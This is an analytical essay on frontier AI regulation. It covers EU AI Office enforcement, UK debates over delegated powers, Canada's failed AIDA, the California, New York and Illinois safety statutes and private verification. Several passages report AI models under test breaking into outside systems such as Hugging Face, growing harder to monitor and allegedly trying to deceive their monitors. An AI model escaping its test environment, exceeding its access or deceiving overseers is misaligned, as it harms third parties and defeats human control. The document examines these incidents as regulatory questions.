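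The code was due in May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but the Commission received the final version on 10 July. The duties took effect on 2 August, which left companies about three weeks to decide whether to sign. When the code came out, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on which companies counted as providers of general-purpose models. These delays were less of a problem for companies because enforcement would not start until a year after the duties took effect.

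Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company can also sign part of the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Refusing to sign, as Meta did, carries no fine. Meta owes the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as OpenAI does, but it has to work out and defend its own way of meeting them. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The code may also become the standard for judging companies that did not sign. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the AI Office as expecting developers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters "another way". Mätzler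 is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so this is a view from the providers' side. If this is right, a company that refuses to sign can choose its own methods but must still meet the code's standard of care.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the code since 2025. Its report on risk responsibilities, published on 28 October 2026, builds on the existing text of Commitment 8 with a legal analysis, priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. This advice forms another layer of detail beneath the code.

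### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

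The AI Office had spent the previous year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office has also been gaining the expertise that Schuett and colleagues thought regulators lacked. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it can now draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford University, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

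According to Mätzler, the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date looks right. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

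By then the Commission had a more urgent subject to ask about, which was AI models gaining access to outside organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the companies that had received requests.

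On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

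In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained the second round of questions by saying that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If so, moving the deadlines into the Act would not help much, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whether the deadline is two days or fifteen. Better monitoring would help, and so would a regulator that can check for incidents itself.

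An open letter to EU leaders in November made the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories include the policy group The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on how much computation a company used and how its models scored in evaluations. They also want the Commission to be ready to use all of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

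The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expect this to happen in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies, and it has fined nobody. Both companies signed the code, so signing evidently does not keep a developer from being investigated. Borak lists Meta's models among those involved in the hacking incidents, but no report of planned proceedings against Meta has followed.

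Any case will have to address whether the Act covers the incidents at all, which the code cannot settle. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about coverage in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's answer that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

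The Commission's view has some support, since Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and it would be awkward if a duty to assess risks began only after the risk had materialised. If a court rejects that view, the 13 experts could not solve the problem by drafting a better measure, because a code can only show how to meet duties that the Act already imposes. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

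## The case for writing the obligations into statute

The seven members of the European Parliament who objected to the third draft of the EU's code of practice could only write a letter. If the change they disliked had been in a bill, they could have tabled an amendment to reverse it. People who want the main obligations in statute think legislators should be able to amend them.

Supporters of statute can still leave some of the detail to regulations. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, in *Democracy Denied?* (2021), proposed putting the principal aspects of a policy in the bill and letting ministers write the detailed implementation. For frontier AI, the act would then set out at least which developers it covers, what they must do, when their obligations begin, and what happens if they don't comply.

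### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose experts agree that a new model adds one chance in a thousand per year of a serious engineered outbreak, and that it will also speed up drug research. Their expertise can't settle whether the benefit justifies the risk, because that depends on how people weigh the two. The people who would bear the risk can vote out a legislator, but not a standards committee or a company's safety team. Under the EU's code, however, each developer sets the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

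In Britain, Parliament examines bills much more closely than regulations. In each House, members debate a bill's principles, go through it line by line in committee, and can propose amendments there and again at a later stage. If the Houses disagree, the text goes back and forth until they settle it. Each House debates regulations at most once and, with very few exceptions, cannot amend them. Under the "affirmative" procedure both Houses must approve the regulations, and under the "negative" procedure they stay in force unless either House objects.

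This matters most when a set of regulations contains both good and bad provisions. If a minister proposes a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, with an exemption for models that a company uses only internally, a legislator who supports the deadline but opposes the exemption has to accept both or vote down both.

Parliament rarely votes down regulations. Between 1968 and 2021 the Lords defeated the government on six motions, concerning five sets of regulations. When peers delayed cuts to tax credits in 2015, the government set up a review, which recommended letting the Commons override the Lords. In *The Legislative Process* (2018), the Lords Constitution Committee concluded that without amendments or a real risk of defeat, Parliament was doing little more than "rubber-stamping".

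Supporters of delegation can reply that bills get little scrutiny too. Between 2006 and 2021, MPs spent only 24% of their time in the chamber debating bills, according to the Bennett School (2022), a public policy school at Cambridge. Only 11.6% of the government bills that Parliament passed had been scrutinised in draft. A minister can also withdraw draft regulations that attract criticism and bring back a better version, so members have some influence even without a power to amend.

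A more awkward problem for the legitimacy argument is that elected members may not use the chance a statute gives them to decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act, for example, sets no acceptable level. I still think the argument is good for choices that depend on values, such as whether anyone may halt a release, but weak for choices such as how many times to run a test.

### Skeleton acts

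A skeleton act, which its defenders prefer to call a framework act, leaves so much to regulations that legislators cannot tell what it will do. A related worry is the Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend or repeal an act of Parliament by regulations.

*Democracy Denied?* came out in November 2021, on the same day as *Government by Diktat* (2021), a parallel report by another Lords committee, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. Both committees accepted that delegation is necessary, since Parliament could not get through the mass of detail otherwise, but they complained that ministers had started to delegate the policy itself. In its first five years or so, the delegated powers committee had denounced only four bills as skeletal. By 2021 it could list at least four from the Brexit period alone.

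The committees asked Elizabeth Gardiner, the government's chief drafter of bills, how this happens. She said officials sometimes have not worked out the detailed policy when the bill is due, but there are practical or political reasons to introduce it anyway. The scrutiny committee answered that such a bill is premature.

Leaving the detail to regulations may not even save time. Gardiner gave the example of the Childcare Bill of 2015, which the government introduced soon after an election to keep a promise. Progress then stopped for months while officials worked out the policy and added it to the bill.

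The two committees recommended, among other things, that:

- the government declare openly when a bill is a skeleton, justify it, and explain what limits the powers;
- regulations under a skeleton act go through a tougher procedure, in which Parliament sees a draft and can propose changes;
- Henry VIII powers never go into a bill "just in case", and regulations under them normally need the approval of both Houses;
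- ministers stop using guidance and similar documents to make what is really law.

In the British model for workplace safety, an approved code of practice has real force in court, but the Health and Safety Executive needs only the minister's consent to approve one. At a hearing in July 2022, Lord Blencathra, who had chaired the delegated powers committee, said codes of practice were among the devices that let ministers avoid making regulations and the scrutiny that comes with them. Gardiner disagreed and said that such codes were long established.

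That hearing, recorded in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government responses to the DPRRC and SLSC's special reports* (2022), was about the government's replies to the two reports. The chair called the replies "almost wholly negative". Mark Spencer, the leader of the Commons, answered that the government had accepted four of the delegated powers committee's 22 recommendations in full and ten in part. It had added the committee's principles to its internal guide for people preparing bills. The government would not promise that policy would always be in the bill, and Spencer said he did not recognise the term "skeleton".

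Baroness Evans, the leader of the Lords, made the best case for the government, arguing that in fast-moving fields such as digital technology and medical devices, a prescriptive act could need amending "time and time again". Lord Lisvane replied that her argument supported the committees. Parliament should approve the aim, he said, and regulations could then deal with how to achieve it.

The aim of an AI law is easy to state, but a legislator who votes for "Developers must keep severe risks to an acceptable level" learns very little about what developers will have to do. Publishing draft regulations alongside the bill, as the scrutiny committee suggested, would help. Members could then see how ministers meant to use the powers, although later ministers could replace those drafts.

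The committees' dividing line can also be used to check the Tony Blair Institute's plan, which would mostly keep five matters out of a British AI act. Two of these, evaluation metrics and reporting formats, are plainly implementation. Thresholds and requirements are more than that because they determine who has to do what, so an act without them would probably be skeleton legislation.

### Ministers' power to rewrite the Online Safety Act

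In 2026 the British government and its critics had this argument over AI chatbots. The Online Safety Act 2023 runs to about 300 pages and took years to negotiate. In January, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was generating sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the scandal because of limits in how the act applies to chatbots.

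The prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the gap. "The technology moves on so quickly that the legislation struggles to keep up", he said, as Ziady reported in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (2026). But the government sought powers for ministers instead of writing the missing duties into a bill. At the start of March it added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, then in its late stages in the Lords, that would let ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. The stated purpose, according to Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*, was to "minimise or mitigate the risks of harm to individuals" from illegal AI-generated content. A second clause, in a bill on children's wellbeing and schools, would let ministers modify existing acts to limit children's access to particular online services.

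Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, estimated that the changes could amount to a third of the act. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports other objections, including that companies might find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs, and easier to challenge rules that Parliament had barely considered. Woods also pointed out that a bill about crime can only support rules about illegal content, while chatbots also raise problems of addiction and mental health.

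Some of the people Yan interviewed were not alarmed by the powers. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, thought the powers were not necessarily unlimited, because they were tied to specific harms. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer, noted that ministers could already extend the act's list of offences through regulations.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, told the Lords on 18 March that the "very broad power is not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Another independent peer spoke of "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10". The Lords voted for Kidron's alternative that day. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that her proposal would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content.

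MPs rejected the new offences in April, as Figueiredo reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). When the bill returned to the Lords, the government said it shared the aim but argued that regulation under the existing act was more coherent and easier to enforce. It offered a duty to report on progress by December 2026. One peer objected that a progress report would "protect absolutely no one today".

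The government got its powers when both bills became law at the end of April. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use those powers to amend the Online Safety Act.

The government's point about enforcement deserves some weight. A hastily drafted criminal offence could have been worse than a delay, and Kidron's version would have exposed developers to prosecution for what a chatbot produced. But Starmer's reason for the power is less convincing. The clause went from announcement to law in about two months, and a clause containing an actual duty could have passed as quickly if the government had finished its policy.

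Parliament debated and voted on the power, so the critics' complaint about scrutiny applies mainly to the regulations made under it. But the debate could be perfunctory. Rights for Children's *Last-Minute Powers* says that only one MP addressed the danger of open-ended Henry VIII powers when MPs considered the power over children's access.

In October the government tried something similar with AI developers. It proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

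### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

If a duty is in a statute with a start date, companies know when they have to comply. A framework act may come into force but impose no duties until a minister makes regulations. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was never passed, would have left companies waiting for regulations in this way.

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the third part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. The act's main duties fell on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, whether or not they were frontier developers. It defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations the government had not yet written.

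| Subject | In the bill | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High-impact systems | What makes a system high-impact |
| Risk | Companies must identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | How they must do it |
| Incidents | Companies must notify the minister of material harm | The details of notification |
| Penalties | Fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaching the main duties | A separate scheme of administrative penalties |

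A company reading the bill in 2022 could learn the maximum fine but not whether the act applied to it.

In a companion document published in March 2023, the government planned six months of consultation on regulations after the bill passed, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and three more before the rules took effect. The act would therefore start to bind companies at least two years after Parliament passed it, and no earlier than 2025.

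Critics objected that Parliament could not judge a law that did not specify its scope. In late 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, largely conceded the point. He proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI. The government had therefore been able to define the scope in the bill, but by then it had lost well over a year, and a parliamentary committee had to study what was in effect a different bill.

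The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. A fully detailed bill at the same stage would also have failed that day. The missing detail gave opponents a good reason to resist and delayed the bill, but it was not the immediate cause of its failure. The dispute over the privacy parts of C-27 also contributed to the delay.

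Since then Canada has moved away from the idea. Evan Solomon, who became its first minister for AI in May 2025, said the following month that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. At the end of 2025 Canada still had no general AI statute. It had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI from 2023 and an AI safety institute that the government set up in late 2024.

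A long statute does not guarantee speed either. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027. Dates set in an act can also change. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models make better use of a start date. The duties took effect on a fixed date that did not depend on the code of practice being ready, with binding rules from the Commission as a fallback. A framework act could also fix a start date and impose a simple default duty until the regulations are made. That would answer most of the objection that a framework act is empty without regulations.

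### What a later government can undo

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. Regulations usually fall between the two. A British minister who wants to weaken them must follow the procedure in the parent act, which may mean a vote in each House, but needs no new bill and faces no amendments.

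The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, warns that a future minister may use the powers in a framework act, and that each such act makes the next easier to justify. Lord McLoughlin, a Conservative who chaired the delegated powers committee in 2022, told ministers he had every confidence that Conservatives would not misuse such powers, but was less sure about future governments. Four years later, Labour ministers took the power to rewrite the Online Safety Act.

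A handful of rich frontier AI companies have a strong interest in lighter duties, and a government that wants their investment may agree to them. If the duty to report incidents is in regulations, ministers can lengthen the deadline without much public argument, whereas to change an act they have to defend the change through every stage of a bill.

In Britain, though, a government with a large majority can usually pass the bill it wants. The EU also amended its AI Act less than two years after publishing it. A statute protects the obligations from change better where different parties control different parts of the legislature, as they often do in the United States. That protection disappears if the act lets ministers amend its duties by regulation, known as a Henry VIII power, because they can then change the statute almost as easily as the regulations.

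Because a statute is hard to change, it also hampers a later government that wants stricter rules. One solution is to give ministers a power to tighten the rules but not loosen them. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act has a mild version of this, since the regulations and codes that replace older safety laws are supposed to maintain or improve the standards in them. An AI act could set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and let ministers shorten it but not lengthen it. If 15 days proved too short for a developer to find out what had happened, the government would have to go back to Parliament to extend the deadline.

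## What California, New York and Illinois put into statute

Three US states have written the deadline for reporting an AI incident into statute. California did so first, with SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois then copied most of its wording. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so these laws will matter well beyond the states' borders unless Congress preempts them.

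Each legislature set in statute which companies have duties, what they must publish, how quickly they must report incidents and the maximum fine. It let each large developer decide most of the content of its safety measures, in a framework that the developer writes and must then follow.

### Three versions of one law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *California § 22757.12* (2025), Counsel Stack's copy of the law's framework section, lists no amendments since enactment.

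The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) traces the history of New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's.

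New York's original bill would also have banned some releases. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a developer could not have released a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers could have made this vague duty specific by defining an unreasonable risk, but they dropped it. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to describe how they review risks before a release, but neither it nor the laws of California and Illinois forbid a release on safety grounds.

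Illinois moved fastest. Its Senate revived a dormant bill in May 2026 and passed it 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
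|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; more duties for "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The same, with a description "in detail" | The same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
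| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office can fine companies that fail to register | Attorney General; the state emergency agency can fine companies that fail to register |
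| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The fines are small compared with Europe's. A company with $10 billion in revenue risks up to $300 million under the AI Act and up to $1 million per violation in California. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the main penalty clause in each state covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

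### What the legislators decided

The legislators did make some choices that depend on values. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Legislators therefore decided how large a harm has to be for these laws to apply, but they let each developer set its own thresholds for how likely that harm may become before it must hold a model back.

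The compute counted toward the threshold includes any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it, the total passes 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer.

The statutes are most specific about minor matters. With each new model, a developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the developer's website address. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. But *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for members just before the final votes, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers must explain "whether and how"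 they manage catastrophic risks.

The detail in these statutes has real force in incident reporting, where small differences in wording can change the deadline. Suppose engineers see strong signs on a Monday that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and confirm it ten days later. California gives the company 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the company could argue that it has 25 days from that Monday. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be that Monday.

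None of these deadlines applies unless the event is a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same way. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

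An OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian health portal apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it under any of the three laws unless it involved deception of the fourth kind. None of them has a category like the EU code's for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's bill was broader before it was amended to answer opponents. The Assembly committee lists, among those changes, the narrowing of some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. To require reports of intrusions like this one, the California legislature would have to amend the act.

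### How a company's own document becomes binding

All three statutes require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the dangers of using its own models internally.

SB 53 turns a developer's promises about safety into legal duties. Its penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, lists a developer's failure to "comply with" its own framework as a violation, alongside failure to report an incident. Suppose a framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for four weeks, and the company releases one after a single week. The Attorney General would have to prove what the framework promised and that the company did not do it, but not that one week was too short or that anybody was harmed.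 The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

This is stricter in one way than Britain's approved codes, which let a company use a better method at once. A Californian developer that finds a better method than the one in its framework must change the framework before using that method.

Changing it is easy, though. No official has to approve the new version. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and the statute sets no standard that the justification must meet. A company could cut its promised testing from four weeks to one on a Monday, release a model that Friday and publish the change nearly a month later. It would be taking some risk, because the old promise would still be on its website and SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework. (There is an exception for reasonable statements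 in good faith.)

The larger weakness is that a company can promise very little. If its framework commits it to "testing that we consider appropriate", the Attorney General has almost nothing to enforce. A competitor that promises four weeks of testing takes on a legal risk that the vaguer company avoids, which presumably encourages both to keep their commitments vague.

A state has some ways to challenge a vague framework. The penalty clause also covers failure to publish a "compliant document", so an Attorney General could argue that a framework with no content does not comply. That argument should be easier in New York, where a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, than in California, where it must describe how it "approaches" each one. Wiley Rein nonetheless describes the two states' wording on frameworks as the same. No court has yet decided how much detail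 is enough.

Frameworks can also give legal force to outside standards. One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer that commits in its framework to following an ISO standard breaches state law if it ignores the standard, but the standard stays voluntary if the developer instead explains that it finds the standard unsuitable.

### Finding out about a breach

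A state can enforce a developer's framework only if it learns that the developer has departed from it, and published documents may not reveal this. In all three states a developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full version for five years, but California's law does not require it to send that version to the state. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office an unredacted framework.

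Employees are another source of information. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation. California's legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. New York's act contains no whistleblower protection.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions, but it can require the auditor to read those on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer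 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor would catch the company that promised four weeks of testing and did one, but not a company that promised one week and did it, because the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements and does not judge whether the model is safe. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, but does not name anyone to write equivalent standards for AI. If the Attorney General asks for the report, the developer can hand over a redacted version, so the state may not see everything the auditor saw.

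An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits too, starting in 2030. The legislature removed that requirement and a maximum penalty of $10 million in the same round of changes.

### The powers left to officials

California left its officials very little to decide. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. The advice does not itself change the law. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General rewrite these definitions by regulation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, but the legislature removed that power.

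SB 53's rules for developers grant only one power to make regulations, and it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The office may use it to designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are roughly equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then comply with California's requirements by following the federal ones. If the federal requirements become too weak, the office must revoke the designation.

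New York delegated more, creating an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". The office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as more information after an incident or a duty to send frameworks to the office. It can therefore add to what companies disclose without new legislation. Its authority to prescribe a minimum period of testing would be weaker, because the act sets no such safety standards and a developer could argue that the office was creating a new duty instead of implementing an existing one.

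The New York office also has smaller powers. It decides the form and content of a statement that large developers must file before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and the department charges them for the cost of running the scheme. This filing requirement is the closest the act comes to banning a model, and a company that ignores it faces a fine of $1,000 a day plus the unpaid charges. A developer also needs the office's agreement to depart from quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, whereas in California it can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state.

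The Illinois act gives its emergency management agency similar work with forms, fees and schedules, but has no counterpart to New York's general power to make regulations. The agency can recommend changes to the act in its yearly report, first due by January 2029. Its most important power may be to designate federal rules as equivalents. In California and New York, following a designated federal rule satisfies only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois it can satisfy the whole act, if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. The agency makes the designation on its website. The act requires it to designate at least one such rule and has no provision for the case where none exists.

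### The powers in SB 1047

A year before SB 53, California considered giving officials a much larger role. *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. By January 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a "covered model", among other things. Officials could therefore have changed the threshold themselves, subject to the board's approval, whereas under SB 53 they can only recommend that the legislature change it.

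Newsom does not seem to have vetoed the bill because of these powers. His published objection was mainly that it selected models by size and cost instead of how people use them. He also called for a law that could adapt as the technology changed, which is, if anything, a reason to let officials update the threshold. His message stressed the need to "get this right", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), and he set up the working group whose report SB 53 follows.

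Opposition to delegation is easier to find in the history of SB 53. The Assembly committee's list of changes made "to address opposition concerns" includes removing the Attorney General's power over definitions, but the committee does not identify who objected to that power or why. The same changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so the opponents wanted a lighter law, with a fixed definition as part of it, and not only legislative control over detail.

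### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first big case against a frontier developer since SB 53 took effect appears not to rely on that law. On 16 November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to businesses of every kind. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, but press accounts of the complaint mention no such claim.

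Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls and constant oversight. His office had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI in the complaint of answering with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has tested the allegations.

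SB 53's definitions may partly explain the choice. The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, and nobody has put the damage near $1 billion, so it does not fit the first three kinds of critical safety incident. It might fit the fourth, since Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors, but he would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework would depend on what the framework promised about test environments. The ban on misleading statements looks closest to his complaint, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the framework.

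The remedies also differ, since SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while in the nuisance and unfair competition case Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The New York and Illinois acts expressly preserve duties under other laws, so prosecutors there will be able to bring cases on similar general grounds if their own laws allow it.

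## The case for leaving the detail to developers and independent verifiers

Some people would leave the technical detail of AI law to companies or competing private verifiers, rather than to legislators or officials. A statute would only set the result that developers must reach, or require them to be open about what they do. California, New York and Illinois partly follow this approach by letting each large developer write its own safety framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire government-licensed private firms to judge whether their safety work is good enough.

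### The argument against a central regulator

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the theory. Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification.

Ball worries at least as much about other interest groups capturing an AI regulator as about the usual concern, capture by the companies it regulates. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could lose business to AI, and a regulator with broad powers would give them one place to lobby. They might persuade it to require a licensed lawyer to check every legal document a model writes. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such disputes in the open, which is close to what supporters of detailed statutes say.

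Ball also doubts that an agency could do the job. Supervising AI will probably require heavy use of AI, and governments are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may not pay for it. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacked money and modern computers despite support from both parties. Companies may be reluctant to share sensitive information with a body that can punish them.

These are real problems, but Ball's alternative does not escape them. It depends on a government commission that can tell a competent verifier from an incompetent one, and that commission would need money and experts too. (Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire good people.)

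### A market in verifiers

Ball's proposal works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private verifiers.
2. Each verifier publishes its own technical standards. A developer chooses a verifier, or stays out of the scheme.
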